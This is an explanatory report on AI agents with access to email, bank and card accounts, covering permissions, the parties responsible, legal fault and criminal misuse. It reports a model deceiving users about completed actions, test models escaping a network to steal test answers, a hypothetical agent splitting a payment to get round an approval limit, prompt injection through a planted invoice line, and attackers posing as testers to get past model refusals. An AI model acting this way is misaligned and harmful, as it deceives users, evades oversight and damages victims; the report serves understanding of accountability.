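# AI systems with access to personal and financial accounts: who builds them, how they cause harm, and who is responsible

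## What are these AI systems, and who builds, connects and runs them?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal a person gives it, such as booking a trip or settling an invoice. It plans the steps and carries them out through other software, with limited human direction at each step. Most agents on sale today run on large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. During 2025 and 2026, AI companies, brokers and card networks connected agents to email, personal records, payment cards and investment accounts, and businesses gave them access to internal databases.

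Access of this kind can make an error more harmful. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, its user may notice before paying, but an agent that can reach the account may send the money before anyone checks. Several organisations will have had a part in that payment: the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, perhaps an employer that put the product to work, and the bank that sent the money. Who should be held responsible depends largely on what each of them controlled and could have known, whether the cause was a crime, carelessness or behaviour that nobody intended.

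### What makes a system an agent

These systems have no single agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, convened more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff to identify the features that bear on legal liability. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, 2026) presents the results. One feature is autonomy, or how much the system does between instruction and outcome without a human. Another is planning, in which the system splits a task into parts, chooses how to do them, and tries another way if one fails. A third is the ability to act through tools, meaning software that lets the model search the web, change a database or request a payment, for example.

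The tools are usually ordinary code, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input. The model may respond differently to the same request on different days. An agent combines the two, so the reliability of a safeguard depends heavily on which part it is in. If a programmer writes a spending cap of $200 into the payment tool, the cap holds whatever text the model produces. If the programmer only puts "never spend more than $200" into the model's instructions, the model will probably comply, but nothing forces it to. In a hypothetical case that IMDA's group worked through, the agent had an instruction to consult its user before acting, but went ahead without doing so.

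The human user normally sets the goal, and the AI system decides how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over to the system. The system picks the means and changes them as new information comes in. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) lists setting goals among the marks of an agent, but in its example the system sets only intermediate goals. An agent would watch the market continuously and change its strategy, while human managers would still specify the portfolio's objectives. By contrast, conventional trading software executes a fixed strategy, and a text-generating model might write an investment report on request. Users also set the goals for the consumer products now on sale, so there is normally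 a human instruction on record to compare with what the agent did.

### One request, from the words to the payment

Suppose a customer has connected an agent to an email account and a payment card, and types "pay this bill", meaning an electricity invoice that arrived that morning.

The product combines those three words with standing instructions from the company that built it, a list of available tools, and often notes from earlier conversations, then sends everything to the model as one long text. For example, a "dot", the personal agent that OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT, starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

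The model's answer is also text, so to search a mailbox it has to write a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the inputs. It might, for example, request a search for the latest message from the electricity company. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, checks it against the agent's permissions, runs the search and appends the result to the text. The model then writes the next call, and the process repeats until the text includes the payee, the amount and the due date. By this point, the same text contains both the customer's instruction and the invoice, which an outsider wrote.

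The customer hasn't said which card to use, whether to pay a late fee, or what to do if the amount is twice last month's. The model fills these gaps, which is solution autonomy in practice.

The agent then has to log in to the customer's account on the electricity company's website or at a bank. The agent that OpenAI released in July 2025 navigated websites on its own computer and prompted the user to log in where necessary (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. The user's stored password can therefore replace logging in by hand.

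If the electricity company takes cards, the customer might then pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The customer reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the customer allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the business sees the actual card details. From there, the payment works like any other card payment. The business submits the charge, and the network passes it to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. OpenAI has warned that risk systems may mistake legitimate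 agent purchases for fraud, so the payment may be declined.

Finally, the website's response goes back to the model, which generates a message telling the customer that the bill is paid. This message can be wrong. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes an industry panel whose moderator imagined an agent that reports buying a plane ticket when no ticket exists. OpenAI found a similar problem in its own testing and scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The ledgers of the bank and the electricity company determine whether the bill is paid, so the customer can check there.

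### Reading, acting and getting in

A permission is what a system is technically allowed to do in an account. The basic distinction is between read-only permission, which lets an agent see balances, transactions or messages, and permission to act, which lets it make changes such as sending a payment, placing a trade or deleting a file. ChatGPT has both kinds. Its finance feature connects a user's financial data for insight and planning. Certain plugins, which are add-ons that link ChatGPT to another company's service, let the user confirm a trade within ChatGPT, and the financial provider then executes it. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* treats installing the plugin, authorising the account, confirming the transaction and executing it as four separate steps.

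Read-only access to a bank account prevents an AI agent from transferring money directly, but how much safer this makes the agent depends on what else it can do. An agent that can read a bank statement and send email could forward the statement to a stranger.

Companies that use ChatGPT can control "read actions" and "write actions" separately for their staff, according to OpenAI's instructions for workspace administrators. When an app gains new abilities, an administrator can accept all of them, only those that read data, or none. Even if the administrator accepts none, abilities that were already on stay on. A different control determines when ChatGPT asks the user for approval, so an action can be available and still need a click each time. Confusingly, OpenAI uses the word "permissions" only for this second control.

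An agent can enter an account with the customer's password or with an access token, and the choice affects how tightly its access can be controlled. With the password, the agent logs in as the customer, so it can open everything the customer can, and the website cannot restrict or block it separately. A password manager may keep the password out of the model's text, but it doesn't change that access. To set up an access token, the customer signs in with the account provider, meaning the bank or other body that holds the account, and agrees to a list of specific powers. The provider then issues a long code that carries only those powers. It can make the code expire, or cancel it without affecting the customer's own login. OAuth, the usual standard for this, calls the listed powers "scopes".

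The two routes look very different to a bank. Software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer, American Banker reported from the panel. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish the agents' activity from his own. He also cited the systems that company treasurers use as a precedent for the narrower route. Those systems already let programs send payments over a direct link to the bank, within set limits and with a log of each action.

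Tokens have their own weakness, because somebody has to choose their scopes. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who link Google apps that they must approve every permission requested for the apps they select. They can select fewer apps but cannot refuse individual permissions for any one of them, so the token is only as narrow as the integrator's request. Later layers can still reduce the access. Workspace restrictions, switches for individual actions and the connected account's existing limits all still apply after the provider authorises access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT's settings cannot grant powers that the provider withheld. The agent can therefore do only what every layer allows, and different parties may control different layers.

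### The chain of parties

In this report, "developer" means whoever trains the underlying AI model. A tool provider supplies software that the agent calls. The integrator combines a model with tools, instructions and account connections to make a usable product. The operator uses that product in its own business, and the user is the individual who gives the product a task. A third party is someone who has no contract to use the system but is harmed by it.

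Publications use different names for these roles. IMDA calls the integrator a "system provider" and the operator a "deployer". Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer", and they point out that the European Union's AI Act uses that term for the organisation that puts the system to use. "The deployer is responsible" can therefore refer to either the integrator or the operator, depending on the source.

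IMDA's group drew up a working list of nine kinds of actor, noting what lies within the control of each and what does not. The group did not present it as a final position, and its members included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Merged into fewer parties, and with the position of banks added from American Banker's reporting, the list comes to this:

| Party | What it controls | What it does not control or cannot know |
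|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and process, safety tests, limits on the model's output, stated uses | How others adapt the model, prompt it and use it |
| Tool provider | The tool's code, security, access rules and rate limits | When an agent will call the tool, and in what context |
| Integrator | Standing instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, points where a human must approve | How far the operator relies on the results; the quality of the operator's data |
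| Operator | Which data the agent reaches; whether it may read, write or delete; staff rules and oversight | Design flaws in the product; failures of outside tools |
| User | The goal, any limits in the request, approvals at set points | Design flaws in the product; failures of outside tools |
| Account provider | Which logins and tokens it accepts, its own payment limits and fraud checks | Often, whether the customer or an agent is acting, and what the customer asked for |
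| Third party | Very little, beyond a challenge or a claim afterwards | Every decision along the chain |

A developer's control also depends on how it distributes the model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and the developer can't shut that copy down.

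Actors further down the table know more about how the model is used and less about the model itself. The developer knows the model's limits and typical failures but does not know that somebody in another country has attached it to a payroll account. The user knows about the payroll account but may never have heard of the failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture, and they give three reasons why warnings are not passed down the chain. Companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Sometimes the company that created a risk has not noticed it. Other risks arise only when one firm's model is combined with another firm's tool and the whole system is running. This last reason is the most troublesome because there is nothing to disclose until somebody combines the parts, so better disclosure would not help.

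Banks don't fit neatly into IMDA's list, which has no separate entry for them. A bank acts much like a tool provider when it publishes a connection for agents, because it writes the code, sets the limits and can see which agent is calling. When a customer gives an agent their password instead, the bank is closer to IMDA's third party, the owner of a system that wasn't designed for agents. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told the panel that American Banker covered that a bank needs to confirm four things: that this is the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A well-made token could do much to confirm the first three. Confirming the fourth requires some record of what the customer wanted, such as the one ChatGPT Wallet makes at each approval.

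### One company in several roles

The table lists roles, and one company can hold several. OpenAI is the developer because it trained GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots, and the integrator because it built dots. It is also a tool provider, since it supplies the wallet, a password manager and the cloud computer on which each dot works. When a private customer uses a dot at home, there is no separate operator between the customer and OpenAI. The argument that knowledge is scattered along the chain is much weaker in this case, because the company that tested the model for failures also designed the product that accesses the customer's accounts. The main things OpenAI can't see are what the customer wanted and what happened inside the bank.

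A business customer adds another link to the chain by becoming an operator. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI offers "specialist dots" for jobs such as accounting, marketing and legal work, which a company configures centrally for its staff. OpenAI also released the framework that dots run on as open source. This software surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls, and another firm can use it to become an integrator itself.

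An organisation can become an operator with very little effort. According to OpenAI's help page, dots became available by default on 18 November 2026 on eligible ChatGPT plans for large companies, universities and healthcare organisations, unless an administrator opted out, and each member can create one. An organisation that did not opt out may now have staff running agents under its name.

### Who supplies such systems now

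OpenAI launched its AI agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) describes how users give a dot a goal and set boundaries for what it may do on its own, and it keeps working in the background. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and requests approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Platformer's Casey Newton tried one on his own business. It answered his bookkeeper's questions and helped fill out a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease, looking through city websites and checking budget files. The dot had free access to the firm's records, though none of these tasks involved a payment.

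At first, using dots with a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of the intended errands, such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or noticing that a television has dropped in price and starting a refund request once the owner approves. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases through the wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) put its paying users at nearly 100 million by the end of September.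 Both figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they show only the most existing customers that dots could reach. The number of people who have given a dot access to their accounts is certainly far smaller.

Customers may not always check every purchase. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits on spending, category or time. Customers would then approve the limits in advance, and nobody would check the individual payments.

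ChatGPT's finance feature is older and requires less access. Users link their financial accounts and see where their money goes. OpenAI first limited it to Pro subscribers, then opened it to Plus subscribers on 30 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT擴展理財功能了！可連結金融帳戶 月費及限制地區一次看* (顏, 2026) on the Taiwanese site NOWnews. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a rival feature that also accesses bank accounts. *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) compared the two in November.

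American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* reports that in a TD Bank survey, 55% of Americans said they use AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. The article offers this as evidence that consumers are taking up agents, but the evidence is weak because asking a chatbot how to save for a holiday would also count as a yes. Given such a large rise in one year, respondents may also have understood the question differently each time.

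Meta aimed its agent, Muse, at the mass market from the start. Muse was released before dots, is free, and topped the download charts in its early days. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, which gives Meta a direct interest in Muse being able to complete purchases as well as look things up. On the day dots launched, Meta announced that Muse could connect to a range of small-business tools, so it can now reach company records as well as personal ones.

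Robinhood, a US brokerage, holds customers' accounts itself, and in May 2026 it launched agentic trading and a credit card for agents. The agent can act, but its money sits in a separate account, and the customer can set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, followed with Coinbase for Agents, through which an agent can manage a portfolio, trade and spend. Both companies let customers use whichever agent they like, so the account provider controls the limits on the agent but may know little about the model behind it. Some other firms, including Schwab and JPMorgan, block outside agents.

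The card networks connect agents to merchants. Visa has added Visa Intelligent Commerce to OpenAI's models so that agents can pay with tokens. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions, and its newer Agent Pay for Machines, released with 30 other companies, lets software buy from software. American Banker gives the example of a small business owner whose agent buys a web domain and pays for hosting within a budget. Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, expects a very high volume of such payments, each for a very small amount. People won't approve each one with a fingerprint, so in practice they give permission by setting the budget.

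OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has almost none of these restrictions. IMDA describes it as designed to do a wide variety of tasks as soon as it is installed, with broad access to and control over the user's device by default. If the device holds saved passwords and an open banking session, OpenClaw may well be able to use those too. When someone installs it at home, no company configures or supervises the system for them, so they do much of the integrator's and operator's work themselves.

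Financial firms also run agents internally, where outsiders see least of them. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for this market in September 2026, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI is launching special ChatGPT tools for bankers and financial services workers*. The bank BNY has more than 100 "digital employees", each with its own tasks, manager and email address, according to Axios' *Scoop*. BNY decides which of its systems they may enter and what they may change. It is both the operator of the agents and the account provider. A customer whose records pass through such an agent has not set its goal or given it permission, and may not know that it exists.

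## How do criminal misuse, corporate negligence and unintended harm differ?

Criminal misuse, corporate negligence and unintended emergent harm differ in what the people around an AI agent wanted, knew and did beforehand, even when the result is the same, such as money sent to the wrong account. In criminal misuse, a person causes harm on purpose, either by using an AI system or by taking over someone else's. In corporate negligence, harm occurs because a company did not take the care that the law or good practice required. Unintended emergent harm comes from behaviour that no one asked for or designed, but that arises from how the system pursues its task or interacts with other systems.

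"Criminal" refers to what someone intended, "negligence" to how careful a company was, and "emergent" to how the behaviour came about. Because the labels describe different things, one loss can fit two or all three of them.

### The law's scale of fault

Criminal courts usually require a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, according to a Just Security article on generative AI. The best-known American ranking of those states of mind is the four-level scale in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute introduced in 1962. Antill (2022), in the Yale Law Journal, calls this scale dominant in American criminal law.

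A person can cause harm with one of four levels of fault, or with none. The most serious level is purpose, which means the person consciously aims to cause the result. Next is knowledge, which means being aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not the person wants it. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence means being unaware of such a risk when the person should have been aware of it. A manager who reads a bad test report and releases the product anyway may be reckless, while one who never opens the report may be negligent.

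| Level | State of mind | Example with a payment agent | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | An employee tells the agent to pay an accomplice | Criminal misuse |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | A seller supplies an agent to a buyer who, the seller is sure, will empty strangers' accounts with it | Criminal misuse |
| Recklessness | Sees a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead | A manager reads that the agent often pays the wrong people, and releases it | Corporate negligence at its worst, and sometimes a crime |
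| Negligence | Should see the risk but does not | Nobody tests the agent before connecting it to the bank | Corporate negligence |
| No fault | Took reasonable care | A well-tested agent finds an unforeseen way round a limit | Unintended emergent harm |

For companies, the most important distinction is between recklessness and negligence. Under the Code, a criminal statute that doesn't specify a state of mind requires at least recklessness. Criminal negligence also requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while an ordinary lack of care can be enough for a civil compensation claim. A merely careless company will therefore usually face a lawsuit rather than a prosecution. Criminal liability without fault is rare. The Code allows it mainly for minor offences and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

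Emergent harm counts as unintended harm rather than negligence only if the people involved took reasonable care. An agent's surprising behaviour is good evidence that nobody wanted the result, but somebody may still have ignored a warning or skipped a test.

The agent itself falls outside the scale, because the Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this matters less than it seems, because courts already infer intent from circumstances and convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), start from the premise that AI systems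 have no intentions. They would hold the people and organisations that use these systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

The two proposals could lead to different results if an agent lies to a supplier and no employee told it to. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the supplier might be able to claim that the company deceived it, while Ayres and Balkin's approach suggests a claim that the company failed to control a risky tool. Under both approaches, a human or a company is responsible for the lie.

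### Deliberate deployment and deliberate harm

A company that connects an agent to its bank account does so on purpose, but it may not have meant to cause a loss. It can still be at fault if one occurs. People often confuse the decision to use a system with an intention to cause harm. An angry customer may mistakenly infer that the loss was no accident because the company chose to release the system, and the company may mistakenly infer that it did nothing wrong because it never wanted the loss.

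Criminal law judges the state of mind separately for each part of an offence. The main US computer-crime statute, published on govinfo, has three versions of one offence. In the most serious, the defendant knowingly sends a program, command or other information and intentionally damages a computer with it. In the other two, the defendant intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage, either recklessly or without any required state of mind about the damage. The maximum prison terms for a first offence are ten years, five years and one year, in that order. The two longer terms apply only if certain harms follow, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, lists intentional access and reckless damage as separate elements, and the government must prove each beyond reasonable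 doubt.

Most companies that run agents have permission to use the accounts, so this statute is only an analogy for them. Its structure still applies, because the connection is deliberate and lawful and the dispute is about the company's state of mind regarding the damage.

Most accidental harm on record comes from systems that were already in use. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* summarises reports that experts and members of the public submitted to the AI Incident Database. A language model classified about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before deployment. Even if all of that 2% were unintentional, they would make up only about 4% of the other half. "Post-deployment" describes when the harm happened, not whether anyone chose to deploy the system, but companies usually release products deliberately.

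These figures don't reliably show how often payment agents go wrong, because reporting is voluntary and the most common type of system in the data generates fake video. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* shows that the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation. Some of that rise may come from changes in what people choose to report.

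### What the published classifications add

Researchers have sorted AI risks by cause for at least a decade, though mostly with larger dangers in mind than misdirected payments. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by four causes: deliberate action, mistakes, interference from the environment, and changes the system made to itself. This separates a tool built for crime from a sound tool that somebody later corrupted by hacking it, feeding it false information or ordering it to do something illegal. Using a respectable company's agent to steal falls into the second group. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most problems could fit more than one category.

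By 2019 many analysts were dividing AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

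Neither division has a separate category for carelessness. One reader commenting on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the author to mean that negligent harm falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. His example fits ordinary usage and is a good reason not to assume that calling something an "accident" means nobody was at fault.

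*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability, using a chain of yes-or-no questions about a technology's creators. If no single unified group is primarily accountable, the type is diffused responsibility. If there is such a group but it did not expect a major effect on society, the type is impact that is "bigger than expected". If it expected a major effect but not a substantial risk, the type is impact that is "worse than expected". If it expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm, the type is wilful indifference. If it intended harm, the type is state weaponisation when the group was acting for a state and criminal weaponisation when it was not.

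Critch and Russell's scheme usefully adds the category of wilful indifference, which covers creators who foresee harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence and allow it. On the legal scale, this is recklessness or knowledge. But the scheme's questions concern only creators, so it has no natural place for a stranger who hijacks somebody else's agent, or for an operator who sets one up badly. Critch and Russell also designed it for harm to whole societies.

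MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these efforts. It collects risks from existing frameworks and codes each by who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, 1,480 of which had enough detail to code. Of these, it attributes 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to mixed or unclear causes (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and the rest have no clear intent. Some 62% arise after deployment, 13% arise before it, and 25% span both stages or have no stated time.

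These are shares of the risks that experts have written down, so they don't measure how often anything happens or how much it costs. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a very small pilot on the related task of coding real incidents, in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On cause, intent and timing, every model matched the experts' agreed answer more often than the experts had first matched each other.

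The meaning of "intentional" also differs from the law's. For Slattery and colleagues, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a loss that a company foresaw but did not want could count. The effect is clearest with a single case. Suppose an integrator sells an agent knowing that it sometimes pays the wrong account:

| Classification | Where the case would probably go |
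|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, after deployment, alongside faults that nobody could have found |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes such as a race to release |
| Critch and Russell | Wilful indifference, if the harm were large enough |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human or AI, and intentional or unintentional, depending on whether the coder looks at the sale or the payment |
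| The law's scale of fault | Recklessness, if the risk was serious and unjustified |

### One payment of $40,000

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An integrator built the agent on another company's model, and the furniture maker, as the operator, connected it to its bank. The agent then sends $40,000 of the company's money to someone who has never sold it anything.

If an accounts clerk invented the supplier and ordered the payment, this is criminal misuse, because the clerk acted on purpose. The agent did what its user asked, so the developer and the integrator are unlikely to be at fault. The furniture maker is the victim, but it may also have been careless. Perhaps a second employee had to approve every new supplier's first payment until the agent arrived, and nobody replaced that check. Such carelessness wouldn't reduce the clerk's guilt, but it may matter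 when the company tries to recover the money from an insurer.

Now suppose that the clerk is honest, and an outsider emailed an invoice containing a hidden line of text that told the agent to change a supplier's bank details. This is prompt injection, in which a system follows text planted in the material it reads as if the user had written it. The outsider is a criminal, but the attack worked only because the integrator and the operator let the agent both read strangers' documents and change where money goes. If they knew about such attacks and required no human check on new bank details, they may be negligent as well, and they are often easier to find than the criminal.

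In another version, no thief is involved. The integrator's testers found that the agent misreads an account number about once in 10,000 payments, and the integrator shipped it anyway to meet a sales deadline. If its customers make a million payments a month, about 100 will go to the wrong account, so the integrator is practically certain that somebody will lose money. Legally, this fits recklessness better than knowledge, because recklessness depends on whether the risk was justified. If near certainty that somebody will be harmed were enough for knowledge, almost every maker of a mass-market product would be knowingly harming people, since a few units always fail. Releasing the agent with an error that takes a day to fix is much harder to justify than releasing it with one that no known method removes.

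The testers may have known about the fault while the director who approved the release did not. That may not protect the integrator, because courts can combine what different employees knew, as Gervais and Nay note in discussing corporate crime. The furniture maker couldn't sue under the US computer-crime statute, which doesn't allow civil claims for negligent software design, so it would have to rely on other law. If the integrator had disclosed the fault and the furniture maker had switched the agent on anyway, both might be to blame.

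The operator could also be the only careless party. Suppose the furniture maker removed the product's spending limit and deployed the agent without a trial. It chose to deploy the agent this way but did not intend the loss. This is negligence if nobody thought about the danger, and perhaps recklessness if the finance director read a warning and ignored it. If the product had no spending limit by default, the integrator would probably share the blame.

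Finally, suppose everyone took the known precautions. The integrator tested the agent thoroughly, and the operator required a manager's approval for any payment above $5,000. The agent misreads the account number on a $40,000 invoice and requests approval, but the manager is away. To meet the due date, it sends eight payments of $5,000 to the wrong account. This is unintended emergent harm, because nobody asked for it or designed it. If no reasonable company would have expected it, nobody is at fault. Someone still bears the loss, under a contract or a rule of strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault.

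The furniture maker's lawyers would object that a running total for each supplier was an obvious precaution. This argument that the harm was foreseeable could move the case up a row on the scale. Later cases could also move up, because once the first such incident is widely known, the next company that leaves out a running total will find it much harder to call the result unforeseeable.

A real event in July 2026 mixed these categories in a similar way. According to KQED, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its research network and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to their test. A person who did this could face charges for intentional unauthorised access. The way the models sought the answers looks like emergent behaviour, yet a coalition of 15 states alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards and oversight, according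 to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That allegation of corporate failure doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having wanted the break-in.

### Competitive pressure and other causes further back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that talk of accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. Their main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. But engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

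The objection is strong against a simple split between accident and misuse. It is weaker against a scheme that includes negligence, because a negligence claim can cover the decision to turn off the brakes. Such a claim would have more trouble addressing the market pressure behind that decision, since a court that orders a company to pay still can't order the industry to be less competitive.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that to tell when structure matters most, we can ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one party had behaved differently. Suppose the integrator that shipped a known fault had delayed its release by three months to fix it. If the furniture maker would then have bought an equally faulty agent from a rival, the delay would not have prevented the loss, though blaming the integrator is still fair. If the rivals' products were sound, the integrator's choice explains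 most of what happened.

AI systems can cause harm even when nobody has made a careless decision. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. Agents with access to savings accounts might do something similar if thousands of them moved deposits out of the same bank on the same afternoon, each for a sensible reason. This would be unintended emergent harm if every operator had taken reasonable care of its own agent, but classifying it that way does little to help prevent it, because the danger comes from the number of agents and their similarity.

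The three classes leave out competitive pressure, which regulators need to consider. This omission matters less to a court, because pressure from rivals explains why a company cut a corner but doesn't excuse it. The two concerns are still connected, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe count legal liability among the tools that governments use to change competitive pressure. If every integrator expects to pay for the losses that its known faults cause, a company that delays a release to fix one is at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

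## How do criminals cause harm with these systems?

Criminals cause harm with AI agents in two main ways. Some use an agent themselves to commit fraud, extortion or break-ins, and they mainly have to get past the developer's safeguards against misuse. Others hijack an agent that an honest person has already connected to an email account, a database or a bank, and they have to get past whatever protects the victim's agent and accounts. Different companies are therefore in a position to stop each kind of attack.

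### Criminals who direct an agent themselves

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which investigates misuse of its Claude models and bans the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, collected logins and copied personal and financial records. It then analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom note. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

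Three months later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The group's software split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

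Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests. People still decided whom to attack and what to steal, so this share is a poor measure of blame. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported logins that did not work, so the group had to check its results.

In both campaigns, the attackers told Claude they were security professionals doing authorised tests. Real testers ask for much the same work, and in the espionage campaign each small task looked legitimate on its own. This limits what developers can achieve by training models to refuse criminal requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

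By 2026 these methods had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes states, criminal groups and individuals all running similar operations. One set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

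A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. ShinyHunters affiliates stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider, and one of them ran an online shop for stolen card details. People whose card details are sold this way may never have used an AI agent themselves.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't typical, and it can see only what happens on its own service. The attacks were mostly familiar, such as phishing, stolen logins and the use of known software flaws. According to Anthropic, AI mainly reduced the cost of attacks, which makes it worthwhile to target victims who would once have been too much trouble. These may now include small firms with modest bank balances.

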